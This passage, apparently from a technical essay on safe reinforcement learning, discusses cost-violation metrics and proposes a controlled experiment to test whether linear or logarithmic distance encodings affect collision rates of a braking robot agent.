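*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit and the average excess in those episodes. For the agent with one bad episode in 40, the share is 2.5% and the average excess is 975. *CRAX* (2026) adds up the excess cost over all of training. This total can differ between two agents that end with the same reward and cost.

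### A test that isolates the encoding

A test of the encoding has to hold the reward fixed, which recent work doesn't always do. In *DOBB*, Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang (2026) surround each robot with a rectangle that grows with its stopping distance and the uncertainty about its position. They argue that an agent given these quantities as separate inputs still has to learn how much distance to keep. With the rectangles, the robots failed in 2.6% of cases on average, the lowest rate among the methods compared. But the method also calculates the reward from the rectangles, so the result doesn't show how much the observation encoding contributed.

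The following procedure would separate the two:

1. Fix the reward, the cost, the algorithm and the training budget. Give the new encoding to the same parts of the system each time, because coordinates that suit a shield can be worse for the agent's own learning. Add any sensor noise to the physical state, before encoding it.
2. Train a reference agent on the full state. If it also collides often, change the reward or the training before comparing encodings.
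3. Before training the other agents, list the states from opposite sides of the safety boundary that each encoding merges. Measure the contrast at the boundary and locate the jumps.
4. Start test episodes at set distances on both sides of the boundary. Past the boundary, violations are unavoidable, but the test can show whether the safety critic recognizes the danger. Start episodes on both sides of each jump as well, because random starts can miss narrow bands of failure.
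5. Change the sizes of the obstacles after training, to find out whether the agent responds to an obstacle's edge or has memorized a distance from its centre.
6. Report violations by the starting distance from the boundary, along with the total cost and the longest run of unsafe steps.

For the braking robot, such a test could compare the linear and logarithmic distance encodings, which carry the same information. At the 1 m/s boundary, which is 0.25 m from the wall, the logarithmic encoding has more than three times the contrast of the linear one. If low contrast causes crashes, the linear agent should crash more often than the logarithmic one from 0.27 m or 0.30 m, but not from 0.65 m. The difference in crash rates should be smaller at 2 m/s, where the logarithmic encoding has only about twice the contrast. If the linear agent also crashes more often from 0.65 m, it may not have learned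 to brake at all.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of test episodes, because agents trained the same way can behave very differently. If runs vary as much as they did in Hao's experiment, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with 80% probability would take about 165 runs per encoding. A small pilot can show whether the task needs that many.

Repeating the comparison with a larger training budget would help identify the cause of the difference. The difference should shrink with longer training if it comes from low contrast, but remain if it comes from merged states.
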